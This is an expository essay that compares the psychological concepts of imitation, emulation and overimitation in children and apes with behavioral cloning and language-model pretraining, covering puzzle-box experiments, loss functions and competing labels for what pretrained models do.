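# Imitation, emulation and overimitation as lenses on behavioral cloning

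## What imitation, emulation, overimitation and behavioral cloning mean

In a well-known experiment on social learning, a demonstrator pokes a stick into a hole in the top of a puzzle box, where it does nothing, and then into a hole in the front, where it brings out a reward. An observer watches and then gets the stick and the box. The observer may copy both moves or only the one that works.

Comparative psychologists, who study how behavior and cognition differ between species, have names for these possibilities. Imitation is copying the form of the demonstrator's actions. Emulation is learning from the results of those actions and achieving them in one's own way. Overimitation is copying actions that don't help cause the result, such as the poke into the top hole. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005)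 found that chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless poke once they could see inside the box, while children kept making it.

AI researchers also build systems that learn from demonstrators. Behavioral cloning trains a system to predict what a demonstrator would do in each situation, and pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, has the same mathematical form. Psychologists and AI researchers have both used the terms imitation and emulation for such systems, and they disagree over which word fits a pretrained language model. The disagreement is partly about the machines and partly a result of psychologists having used the words in several incompatible ways.

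### Emulation

In 1896, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan distinguished copying an act from copying its result, and remarked that people commonly call both imitation. The distinction became an active research question about ninety years later, after an experiment with a rake.

Tomasello, Davis-Dasilva and colleagues (1987), in *Observational learning of tool-use by young chimpanzees*, gave chimpanzees a T-shaped bar and a piece of food they could reach only with the bar. Some watched an adult chimpanzee rake the food in, while the controls saw the same adult but no raking. Among the four- to six-year-olds, the observers learned to use the bar much more readily than the controls. None of the eight- to nine-year-olds learned to use it. The adult also used a two-step technique to free food trapped at the edge of the platform, but none of the observers copied it.

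Tomasello and colleagues concluded that the younger observers had learned what the bar was for. The observers had not learned the adult's technique, but they had gained more than an interest in the bar (which psychologists call stimulus enhancement), because the controls handled the bar too and never used it as a tool. The developmental psychologist David Wood had used the word "emulation" in 1989 for children who reach the same end as an adult by their own methods, and Tomasello applied it to the chimpanzees in 1990.

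The term "emulation" fit the chimpanzees only loosely from the start. Wood had in mind learners who find their own way to the goal, but the chimpanzees found no other way to reach the trapped food and failed to get it. One could equally describe them as crudely copying the movement of the bar, picking up the raking but missing the two steps. Psychologists have never fully settled whether copying what an object does counts as emulation or as a kind of imitation.

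Since 1990 the word "emulation" has taken on several meanings. In the simplest sense, it means reproducing a result. The observer has seen that the food can end up within reach and tries to get it there. Other writers use it to mean learning affordances, the things an object makes possible, for example that a lid comes off or that a stick can serve as a rake. In 1997 Tomasello explained chimpanzee nut cracking this way. In his account, a young chimpanzee finds open nuts, whole nuts and stones in one place, sees from others that nuts can be opened, and works out the rest. Knowledge of affordances can carry over to a new task, while a copied result may not. Others write about goal emulation, in which the observer works out what the demonstrator was trying to do and pursues that goal, even if the demonstrator failed.

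Researchers also disagree about the history of the term "emulation". According to Horner and Whiten, it first referred to copying results and only later to learning about affordances. In *Copying Actions and Copying Outcomes* (2006), Nielsen says that Tomasello's 1990 usage already concerned the properties of objects and the causal relations between them, and didn't require understanding the demonstrator's goal. Nielsen then uses "emulation" for children who do understand the goal. So being told only that an animal emulates doesn't let readers determine how much it understood.

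Experiments can separate some of these senses, usually with a "ghost" control, in which objects move without anyone moving them. In *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos*, one control group of birds saw a tool rake in food by itself, and another saw a demonstrator eat food that had slid into reach without any tool. Neither group did as well as birds that saw a full demonstration, which suggests that seeing only the tool's movement or only the end state was not enough.

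### Imitation, and the scheme of goals, actions and results

The disagreement over "imitation" is similar but tidier. Horner and Whiten use Andrew Whiten and Rebecca Ham's 1992 definition: an observer imitates when it learns some part of the form of an act by watching it. This definition does not specify what the observer must understand.

Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993), in *Cultural learning*, define "imitative learning" more strictly. The observer must reproduce the demonstrator's behavior where it serves its proper function, which in their view implies understanding the intention behind it. Their example is an infant who has seen an adult open a jar. If the infant learns that the jar can be opened, and opens it using habits it already had, it is emulating. If it makes twisting motions on the lid without applying pressure, not knowing that the point is to open the jar, it is only mimicking.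 Tomasello kept this division in *Cultural Learning Redux* (2016).

The argument for the strict sense is that a learner with no idea of the intention cannot tell which features of an action matter. Someone who watches an adult throw a toy airplane overhand has to decide whether the overhand part is essential. But nobody can observe understanding directly, so Whiten's sense is much easier to test. Experimenters can show one group a bolt being pushed out and another group the same bolt being dragged out, then see whether each group favors the method it saw. Testing the strict sense requires indirect evidence. Nielsen describes a study in which infants learned to switch on a light by touching a box with their heads, and the experimenters delayed the light by one second. From about twelve months, the infants looked at the light after touching the box, as if they were waiting for it. That is decent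 evidence that they expected a result, but expecting a result falls short of understanding another person's intention.

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter proposed in 2002 that researchers should stop starting from labels such as imitation and emulation. In *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, Carpenter and Call compare these labels to chemical compounds and look for the elements that make them up. A demonstration offers three sources of information: the demonstrator's goal, the actions, and the results. The labels then refer to different combinations of the information an observer takes up.

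| Term | Adopts the goal | Copies the action | Reproduces the result | An infant who has seen an adult twist a jar open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (strict sense) | yes | yes | yes | twists the lid the same way, in order to open the jar |
| Emulation | no | no | yes | gets the lid off in its own way, having seen that the jar opens |
| Goal emulation | yes | no | yes or no | infers that the adult wanted the jar open, and tries another method |
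| Mimicry | no | yes | yes or no | makes the twisting motion without knowing what it is for |

The "yes or no" entries follow a decision tree for roboticists in *Abstraction Levels for Robotic Imitation* (Lopes, Melo and colleagues, 2010). In that tree, an observer who copies the action without the goal is a mimic, whatever happens to the jar. Usage varies in borderline cases. Carpenter and Call mention that other psychologists use a separate term, "outcome-sensitive imitation", for copying the action and result without the goal. Whiten's sense of imitation covers two rows of the table, the mimic and the strict imitator. Two researchers can therefore agree on everything a chimpanzee did and still disagree about whether it imitated.

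The scheme also has the advantage of describing individual episodes rather than species, since an observer can attend to actions on one trial and results on the next. Call and Carpenter later added context as a fourth source because circumstances change what the other three mean. For example, if the food at the end of the rake is rotten, an observer may infer that the demonstrator wants something else.

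The table is not a ranking with imitation at the top. Many psychologists treated imitation as the peak of social learning, but Tomasello explicitly declined to call it "higher" than emulation, which he thought was in some ways more creative.

### Overimitation

*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* traces overimitation to Horner and Whiten's transparent puzzle box, and the word itself to later work. Copying the poke into the box's top hole is odd because the observer can see that it achieves nothing. With an opaque box, the observer can't know this, so copying the poke is a sensible precaution.

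Despite its name, overimitation does not strictly require imitation. A child who pokes the top hole with a different grip and motion has still copied a useless step, and most experiments would count this as overimitation. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* notes that experimenters generally record whether observers reproduce irrelevant actions and pay little attention to whether they copy the form of those actions.

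The term "overimitation" leaves open why children copy the useless step. The automatic causal encoding hypothesis is that they take an adult's deliberate actions on a new object to be causally necessary. Alternatively, they might know the step is useless and copy it to be like the adult, which is closer to Tomasello's view.

### Behavioral cloning

Machine-learning researchers use "imitation" more broadly than either camp of psychologists does. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define imitation learning as acquiring a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by observing and imitating a proficient demonstrator, or "expert". Their definition doesn't require the learner to understand the demonstrator's goal. They also note that some tasks call for the demonstrator's exact path, while others allow a different path to a similar end result.

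Behavioral cloning is the most direct method in this family. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the name to a 1996 paper by Michael Bain and Claude Sammut, but the practice is older. Its early example is ALVINN, a self-driving project at Carnegie Mellon University that Dean Pomerleau described in 1988. A small neural network learned to map camera images to driving actions.

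The method starts from a record of N pairs, (s₁, a₁) to (s_N, a_N). Each s is a situation and each a is the action that the demonstrator took in it. For the puzzle box, one pair might be "box closed, stick in hand" and "poke the top hole". The policy π gives a probability to every action in every situation, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities. Training adjusts the network so as to minimize the average

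L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ).

Each term is zero if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. With natural logarithms, the term is about 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and about 2.30 for a probability of 0.1.

Minimizing this average reproduces how often the demonstrator makes each choice, as well as which choice is most common. Suppose a driver turns right at a certain crossroads 80% of the time and left otherwise. Each pair records just one turn, but over many visits the average loss is −0.8 log π(right) − 0.2 log π(left), which is smallest when π(right) is exactly 0.8. More generally, the expected loss is the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learned policy from the demonstrator's, which is zero only when the two agree. Given enough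 data and a flexible enough network, the trained policy matches the demonstrator in the situations that the record covers. The loss does not constrain what the policy does in other situations.

The formula also has no term for whether the box opened, so a useless poke in the record contributes to the loss in the same way as a useful one. This is a practical problem in robotics. Osa and colleagues warn that recorded demonstrations include unnecessary motions that a robot should not imitate, and say that engineers must segment the data to pick out the motions worth keeping.

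For a continuous action such as a steering angle, engineers often minimize the squared error instead of the logarithmic loss. Minimizing either gives the same result if the policy is a normal distribution of fixed width centered on the predicted angle.

### Next-token prediction as the same calculation

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it receives the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁ of an existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training minimizes the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions in all the texts. If we write s for the preceding text, a for the next token and π for p, this is the behavioral cloning loss. The writer of the text is the demonstrator, and each token is an action.

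Next-token prediction uses the same loss as behavioral cloning from driving records, but the data and the setting differ. A driving record can contain the road more or less as the driver saw it. A text rarely contains what its writer was looking at or the discarded drafts, so here s is only part of the situation in which the writer acted. The text also comes from a great many writers, not all of them chosen for their proficiency. If a chemist and a novelist might both have written the same opening sentence, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is a mixture of how each would continue, weighted by how often each kind of writer produces that opening. The next situation in a text is the existing text plus one token, whereas a car's next situation depends on the road and the other drivers.

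Inverse reinforcement learning and ordinary reinforcement learning differ from behavioral cloning in what they optimize. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a demonstrator's behavior the reward that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a question of "why" the expert acts, not "how". Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and reward, can then find a policy that earns the inferred reward. That policy may take a different route from the demonstrator's and may be more successful.

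Outcome-based training needs no demonstrator. The system attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score based on its result, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. On the puzzle box, the score would be 1 if the reward came out and 0 if it did not, regardless of the moves used.

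## Experiments with children and apes

Horner and Whiten's puzzle box study is the usual evidence that children imitate where chimpanzees emulate. They tested 12 wild-born chimpanzees, aged two to six, at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, and 16 children, aged three and four, from nurseries in Scotland. Both groups are small for such an influential result.

### The opaque box and the clear box

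The experimenters used an opaque box and a clear one that were otherwise identical. The human demonstrator removed a bolt covering the top hole before making the useless poke there, and opened a door covering the front hole before making the useful one. The reward was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children. With the clear box, observers could see that a barrier under the top hole kept the stick away from the tube holding the reward. The tube was black in both boxes, so the chimpanzees could not see the food and aim for it.

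Each participant watched three demonstrations before a first attempt and one more before each of two further attempts, then repeated the procedure with the other box. Half started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. Horner and Whiten measured the share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Group (median share of insertions into the top hole) | Opaque box | Clear box |
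|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box mostly stopped poking the top hole once they could see inside. Trial and error can't explain this, because the difference appeared on the first attempt. The chimpanzees that started with the clear box kept ignoring the top hole when the box was opaque, apparently because they applied what they had already seen. None of the differences among the children was statistically significant.

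Horner and Whiten also checked that the chimpanzees knew enough to see why the top hole was useless. Given two rakes, only one of which would touch the food when pulled, the same 12 animals chose correctly a median of 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When a transparent barrier blocked one of two pieces of banana, they chose correctly 75% of the time.

The children might have copied just to please the adult. In a pilot study, children told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying. In the main experiment, she therefore told each child to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, then left the room. The children still poked the top hole. They typically put the bolt and door back before calling her, which hid what they had done, so they probably weren't copying to satisfy her when she returned.

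Claudio Tennie and colleagues have objected that the chimpanzees may have learned only where to act. An animal that sees a stick go into the top of an opaque box might learn that the top is worth poking without copying any action. The main measure can't rule this out because it counts which hole the stick entered. The door provides some evidence against the objection. Some chimpanzees saw the demonstrator lift it, and others saw the demonstrator slide it aside. Those that saw it lifted then lifted it 96% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. So they learned more than a location, although they could have learned how the door moves without copying the demonstrator's hand movement. The bolt provides no such evidence. Only five chimpanzees removed it, with no consistent method, and most found that the stick fitted through a gap behind it. The children matched the demonstrated method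 almost perfectly for both the bolt and the door.

So the study is strong evidence that chimpanzees drop a step they can see is useless, and weaker evidence that they imitate when they can't see whether it is. It also doesn't explain the children's behavior. Horner and Whiten suspected that children attend more to what a demonstrator does and assume it is purposeful. They pointed to an earlier experiment in which three-year-olds left out an irrelevant action when the demonstrator had said "Oops" after it.

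### Attempts to stop children from copying

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, attributed overimitation to automatic causal encoding, in which children automatically come to believe that the useless steps they see are necessary. If so, children should keep copying these steps even when the situation discourages it, whereas discouragement should work if they copy to be sociable or out of habit. Lyons and colleagues therefore tried several ways to stop the copying.

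An experimenter first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. He took toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar containers, adding pointless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked the children which actions he "had to do" and which were "silly", and praised correct answers. He then used a mix of useful and useless steps to take a toy turtle out of a new, largely transparent object, told the child to get the turtle out "however you want", and left the room. Each child tried two of three such objects, called the Puzzle Box, the Cage and the Dome. A baseline group of 62 children had the same training but saw no demonstration on the new objects.

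The children who had watched the adult were far more likely than the baseline group to operate the useless parts. The odds ratios were 147.0 for the Puzzle Box, 21.9 for the Cage and 5.1 for the Dome. Odds ratios compare odds rather than percentages, so if 20% of a baseline group used a part, an odds ratio of 5.1 would mean that about 56% of the children who had watched the adult did. The children who were best at spotting silly actions during training copied as much as the others.

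However, the children did not copy everything. The useless step on the Cage was to rotate a metal basket, and some children saw the adult do this with an awkward handle on top. Of the children in that group who rotated the basket, 78% chose an easier way, either using a handle on the side or gripping the wire mesh. Children also preferred pulling the Puzzle Box's bolt to pushing it with an inconveniently short tool. They seem to have learned that the basket has to turn and the bolt has to come out, and worked out for themselves how to do it. In Carpenter and Call's terms, they reproduced a useless *result* but were flexible about the action. This fits automatic causal encoding quite well, since a child who only wanted to match the adult would have little reason to save effort.

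Lyons and colleagues next tested whether children would still copy outside the experimental setting. The experimenter told each child that the study was over and gave them a prize. He then pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back for the next participant, and asked the child to check while he hurried to get ready. Of the Cage, the Dome and the Puzzle Box, copying fell significantly only on the Puzzle Box, where children still operated the useless part four times as often as the baseline group.

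In another experiment, the experimenter warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to. They copied about as often as the unwarned children. The warning clearly did not stop the copying, but with groups this small, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that it had no effect.

Only breaking the physical connection reduced the copying of useless actions. These 29 children also saw an object called the Igloo, which had two halves. The adult performed a useless action on one half and a useful action on the other. A connector joined the halves for some children, and a gap separated them for others. The odds of copying the useless action were 5.3 times higher when the halves were joined (p = 0.04), and with the gap children copied no more than a baseline group did. Lyons and colleagues argued that children will accept a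 mysterious mechanism but not one that acts at a distance. If children copied for purely social reasons, the connector should not have affected how much they copied.

### Social motives and norms

The rival explanations are social. Children may want to be like the demonstrator, or they may think they are learning a norm for how one is supposed to do the task. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) write that, if the norm account is right, children will expect everyone to follow the norm and will regard leaving out the step as a mistake.

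*'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes children who protested when a puppet skipped the useless step, sometimes after the puppet had already got the reward. Wanting the demonstrator to like them doesn't explain why children would correct a puppet, and a false belief that the mechanism required the step doesn't explain protests after the reward was out. Children have also copied useless actions that the adult performed after reaching the goal.

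In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) showed 94 children aged five to eight how to do simple things with ordinary objects, such as taking a toy duck out of a clear box, and added a pointless step such as tapping the lid twice. Although the experimenter asked the children to be as quick as they could, 62% copied at least one pointless step. Afterwards the children rated each action on a scale running from a smartly dressed man (sensible) to a clown (silly). Children who had copied a pointless action rated it as sillier, relative to a useful one, than children who had not. If children copied pointless actions because they wrongly believed they were necessary, those who copied should have rated them as less silly, relative to useful ones, than those who didn't.

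The rating result is only just significant (p = 0.05), so it is weak evidence on its own. But other results in the study also suggest social motives. Children copied an average of 2.9 of the five pointless steps from a live demonstrator and 1.2 from a video. Older children copied more than younger ones, although they presumably understood boxes better. However, eye contact just before the pointless step reduced copying among the older children, which would be surprising if they copied simply to bond with the demonstrator. Marsh and colleagues allow that causal confusion may still matter for children under five, the age group where its supporters found most of their evidence.

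Social accounts do not easily explain the Igloo results or similar results elsewhere. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl had an adult retrieve a marble from a clear box after four useless actions. Two touched the box (pushing a lever and pressing a button), and two did not (clapping, and tapping a rod on the palm). Their statistical model estimated the probability of copying at 56% for actions that touched the box and 10% for those that did not. A norm would not by itself explain this difference, because it could just as easily include clapping.

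That gap arises partly because levers are tempting to push. Half of the 28 baseline children pushed the lever without having seen anyone do it, compared with 35 of the 61 who saw a demonstration. The button provides better evidence of the demonstration's effect, since 3 of the 28 baseline children pressed it, compared with 45 of the 61 who saw the demonstration.

Schleihauf and Hoehl also varied how likable the demonstrator was. Before the task, one adult tore up another's drawing and a third comforted the victim. The five-year-olds copied the bully's useless steps about as often as the helper's. This is some evidence against the idea that children copy to bond with the demonstrator, at least when they first encounter a new object.

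### Copying first and refining later

Andrew Whiten and others have proposed a more modest explanation, which they call "copy all, refine later". Most of what adults deliberately do with tools has a purpose, even when a child can't see it, so it is sensible for the child to copy everything and drop the useless parts later. This policy occasionally fails, as when psychologists design a box to include useless steps. Unlike automatic causal encoding, this explanation does not assume that the child is sure the step is necessary, and it predicts that copying should fall when the child gets better information.

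Copying usually does fall. In Schleihauf and Hoehl's experiment, a second adult then fetched a marble without any useless steps, and the estimated probability of copying dropped from 44% to 18%. Cara Evans and colleagues used four demonstrators. When three performed the useless step and one left it out, only about 40% of children copied it on their first try. Children should not give up the step so easily if they had irreversibly absorbed it into their picture of the object, and they should have followed the majority if they were simply conforming.

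Children who have seen a more efficient method do not always use it, though. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which children watched one adult use the useless steps and another leave them out. One of the adults then left, and the children copied whichever adult stayed. They also report that a later study by Nicola McGuigan and Sarah Robertson did not reproduce the most striking result from Lyons and colleagues. In the later study, children of similar age switched to the efficient method once the experimenter declared the session over.

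A mathematical version of the idea that copying is a reasonable inference comes from Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*. Suppose an adult knocks on a toy, stretches it and rolls it, and music plays. The cause might be all three actions, the last two, or only the last. Let h be a hypothesis about which sequences produce music, and d the demonstrations so far. By Bayes' rule,

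p(h|d) ∝ p(d|h) p(h).

Here p(d|h) is 1 if the hypothesis fits everything the child has seen and 0 if it doesn't. The prior p(h) contains the child's expectations before seeing any evidence. In the model, a sequence of n actions has a prior probability of being a cause equal to

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) · e^(−β(n − 2))).

A low p means the child expects few causes, and a positive β means the child expects adults not to waste actions. The values that best fitted the children's behavior were p = 0.1 and β = 1.4. These values give a prior probability of about 0.03 for a single action, 0.10 for two actions and 0.31 for three. So the model starts with a strong presumption that the whole sequence matters, but evidence can overturn it.

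The experimenter told the children she didn't know how the toy worked, then tried five three-step sequences. When the successful sequences were all identical, 20 of 27 children copied all three steps and one used just the last two. When the successful sequences differed in the first step but shared the last two, 10 of 27 copied a full sequence and 7 used only the last two steps, which they had never seen anyone do alone. The strict form of automatic causal encoding predicts full copying in both cases.

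In a second experiment, the adult gave the same varied demonstrations but said she knew the toy and would show the child how it worked. This time 14 of 27 children copied a full sequence and none used the short one. The model accounts for this with the assumption that a teacher chooses examples that lead the learner to the right hypothesis, so a helpful teacher would have shown only two steps if two were enough.

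This is the most precise account of the group, but it has two limitations. Many children did something else (10 of 27 with the ignorant adult and 13 of 27 with the teacher). The toys also hid their workings, so it was reasonable to keep a step that might be useless, and the model alone doesn't explain why children poke the top of a *clear* box. To explain that, one has to assume either that children trust what they see less than adults expect, or that they have a social reason to copy.

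The strict form of automatic causal encoding seems too strong given this evidence. The most likely explanation is that young children assume a deliberate action has an effect, drop that assumption fairly readily when someone shows them otherwise, and increasingly copy for social reasons as they get older. Hoehl and colleagues likewise conclude that overimitation has several motives and that the situation determines which one dominates.

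### How far children and apes differ

Later research supports part of the original finding about apes. Hoehl and colleagues report that studies of bonobos and orangutans agree with the chimpanzee result, and *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) found no evidence that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant. In Zanna Clay and Tennie's bonobo study, children copied actions that had no physical connection to the reward, but the bonobos did not. The experimenter stayed in the room during the children's attempts, which probably added some social pressure.

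This doesn't mean that apes only emulate. The chimpanzees on Ngamba Island made more than half of their insertions in the top hole when they had no way to tell that this was unnecessary. The comparison was also uneven because the demonstrator was human, so only the children were watching a member of their own species.

Humans do not grow out of overimitation. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a transparent puzzle box among the interactive exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. An experimenter posing as a visitor removed the bolt, poked the top hole, and then took a note out through the front, laughed at it, put it back and walked away. Of 100 onlookers who then got the note out, 84 had performed some or all of the useless steps, compared with 18 of 121 people who had seen no demonstration. Adults performed these steps about as much as children did. Of the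 84, 78 removed the bolt by the method they had seen.

None of the visitors knew they were in an experiment, and nobody had taught them anything or asked them to copy. Social pressure is therefore an unlikely explanation, which supports the view that people treat a stranger's actions as information. The groups were not fully random. Visitors who reached the box before the demonstrator could begin went into the comparison group, and they may have been more inclined to work things out for themselves. However, the difference between the groups (84% against 15%) is probably too large to be explained by this.

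The claim that children imitate describes four-year-olds better than one-year-olds. In experiments that Hoehl and colleagues review, 14-month-olds copied an adult's odd action when the adult had freely chosen it, but tended not to when something had forced the adult to do it that way. This selectivity disappeared during the second year, and older children copied in both cases.

It may also describe some societies better than others. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, note that earlier studies outside the West found similar rates of overimitation, but in populations with a long history of contact with Western cultures. They tested people in the Congo Basin who had less contact.

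The usual scoring method makes the contrast look sharper than it is because it ignores how a child performs a useless action. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, note that a child who taps a box with a stick held in the whole hand gets the same score as one who holds it in three fingers, as the adult did. They suggest that some of this behavior is "process emulation", in which the child reproduces the steps of a process by different means. The children who turned the Cage by its easier handle fit that description, and they count as overimitators in the published totals.

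## Arguments for and against applying the distinction to machines

Some researchers treat behavioral cloning as imitation, some describe language-model pretraining as emulation, and others think "imitation" is the wrong word for a system that learns by predicting.

### Competing mappings

Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, offer the most literal mapping of the distinction onto machine learning. They treat behavioral cloning as imitation because it copies an expert's policy rather than its outcomes, and they suggest inverse reinforcement learning as a model of emulation. In one of their examples, a peanut floats out of reach in a tube, and an ape can raise it by adding water. If the demonstrator walks to the water but the observer can only get water by climbing, an observer that copies the walking will fail, while one that has learned that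 the water level must rise can look for another way to raise it. Inverse reinforcement learning allows similar flexibility.

Treating inverse reinforcement learning as emulation fits the algorithms well, but it makes "emulation" mean goal emulation, since these algorithms infer what the demonstrator was after. In a simpler sense of emulation, an ape can notice that a high water level brings the peanut within reach without inferring anything about the demonstrator. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe something closer to this simpler sense. They distinguish reproducing observed changes in the world, which they confusingly call "goal imitation", from working out which of one's own movements correspond to the demonstrator's.

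In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) call language models "imitation engines". They contrast two kinds of mental process. Perception and causal inference are ways of finding out what is true, and new evidence can overturn their conclusions. Transmission passes on what other people have said or done, whether or not it is true. Yiu and colleagues argue that language models are a means of transmission, because nothing in the models' training objective is designed to check text against the world. They therefore group the models with writing, print and libraries, and think it is a mistake to treat them as individual agents. They also compare behavioral cloning to a novice who copies how someone uses a tool without fully understanding how the tool works.

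In their published article, Yiu and colleagues use overimitation as an example of human transmission conflicting with truth-seeking, and they do not say that language models overimitate. They write that what children pass on this way does not rest on a causal understanding that further evidence could change. That seems too strong, since many children drop a useless step after seeing someone succeed without it. Their preprint, *Imitation versus Innovation*, mentioned overimitation only while discussing how children's imitation might differ from that of models. In both versions, they stress that children who want to learn a skill leave out mistakes and failed attempts, which suggests that children's copying involves goals and causes in a way that the models' copying may not.

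Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a popular book about AI, also discusses overimitation alongside machine imitation. According to SuperSummary, Christian suggests that children's copying may come from a sophisticated judgment about what the demonstrator intends. If so, the resemblance to behavioral cloning is fairly superficial, because a policy can minimize the cloning loss on the puzzle box without making that judgment.

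Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) suggest in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* that pretraining may be "emulation" and not "true imitation", the opposite of the label Yiu and colleagues use. They offer this as one possible reason why pretraining needs so much data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 200 billion tokens, while an average twelve-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million. This difference is weak evidence for the label, because children also see and handle the things that people talk about.

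Hillier and colleagues define emulation as reproducing a demonstrator's actions and outcomes without modeling the intent behind them. They credit the distinction to Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner, but those psychologists would use the term "mimicry" for copying actions without their purpose. Carpenter and Call's scheme of goals, actions and results makes the labels easier to compare.

| Source | Method | Their label | Nearest term in Carpenter and Call's scheme |
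|---|---|---|---|
| Torresan and Baltieri | Behavioral cloning | Imitation | Mimicry |
| Torresan and Baltieri | Inverse reinforcement learning | Emulation | Goal emulation |
| Yiu and colleagues | Language-model training | Imitation | Mimicry |
| Hillier and colleagues | Pretraining | Emulation | Mimicry |
| Dupoux and colleagues | Reproducing observed changes | Goal imitation | Emulation |

Yiu and colleagues use "imitation" to mean mostly what Hillier and colleagues mean by "emulation". The last column describes what each method requires the learner to do. A network might still come to represent a writer's goals because doing so improves its predictions, but whether it does has to be tested separately.

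### Acts and products in text

Even with agreed definitions, the distinction would be hard to apply to text, because text blurs the line between actions and results. When someone opens a jar, an observer can tell the twisting from the lid coming off. But when someone writes "therefore", choosing the word is an action and the word on the page is its lasting result, so a model that reproduces the word has copied both.

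However, whether a model that learns to predict text is imitating depends on what counts as the action. A mathematician might spend a month on a proof, abandon three approaches and publish two pages. A model that learns to predict those pages is imitating if the action is the writing. But if the action is the month of work, the model was trained only on the result, like a young chimpanzee that finds cracked nuts and has to work out how to crack them itself. The internal computation that produces each line may also not resemble the mathematician's thinking.

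I would describe pretraining as imitation of the text and as something closer to emulation of the work behind it. The distinction is easier to apply to driving records, because they list the steering movements separately from where the car went.

### A worked example

The puzzle box shows how a clone treats a useless step. Suppose four demonstrators each open the box many times. Three always poke the top hole first and one never does. Nothing in the input tells them apart. If a policy pokes the top hole with probability q, its expected loss for that choice is

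L(q) = −0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q).

| Probability of the useless poke | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 2.26 |
| 0% | infinite |

The best-fitting clone makes the useless poke 75% of the time if it samples from its probabilities, and every time if it always takes the most likely action. A policy that pokes only 5% of the time is more efficient but has four times the loss.

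In Evans's experiment with the same three-to-one split, only about 40% of children copied the useless step on their first try, well below the clone's 75%. This suggests that the children gave the efficient demonstrator more weight than a simple count would. But the two percentages measure different things, since the 40% is a share of children and the 75% is the probability that a single policy with unlimited data copies the step. The children could also tell the demonstrators apart and already knew something about boxes.

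The clone's behavior depends on the assumption that nothing in the input distinguishes the demonstrators. If the input named them, the best clone would always poke when predicting the first three and never when predicting the fourth, and its loss would be zero. A user could then get the efficient behavior by asking for the fourth demonstrator. Real text contains many clues to its author, including names, styles and places of publication.

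Outcome-based training doesn't automatically remove the useless poke either, because the machine gets the reward with or without it. The designer has to penalize time or effort to make the shorter route score higher.

### The predictor objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the word "imitator" for OpenAI's GPT language models in his essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply the primes, but a model that sees the product first has to factor it to predict them. Similarly, a scientist reports the results of an experiment, but a perfect predictor would have to foresee them.

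Yudkowsky argues that predicting which errors someone will make may require a model to understand that person very well. An actress who reproduces a character's errors is not necessarily as error-prone as the character. He concludes that the training task can require more than human ability, and that it would be surprising if GPTs came to think as humans do.

The first conclusion seems right. But I think a commenter on the essay was right to object that a prediction task doesn't determine what kind of system training produces. Experience Machines' *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* makes a related point, that a system can learn one capacity as a means to another objective. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are predictors too, at the level where that description fits AI, because they predict what they will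 sense next. If so, being a predictor doesn't rule out being an imitator, since people can clearly imitate.

The objection also makes little difference to the behavior. In the worked example, a good predictor gives the useless poke a probability of 75% whether or not the network encodes that the poke is useless, so sampling from it will usually produce the poke. The schoolchildren in Marsh and colleagues' experiment similarly copied pointless actions that they rated as silly. In both cases, copying a step is poor evidence that the copier has mistaken it for a useful one.

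### Wanting to copy

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that language models imitate but thinks they do it very differently from people. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that humans imitate "because they want to", even if the motive is unconscious. You may take up skateboarding if someone you admire does, but probably not if someone you despise does. In pretraining, by contrast, training on a token in some context directly makes the model more likely to produce it there, without any motive.

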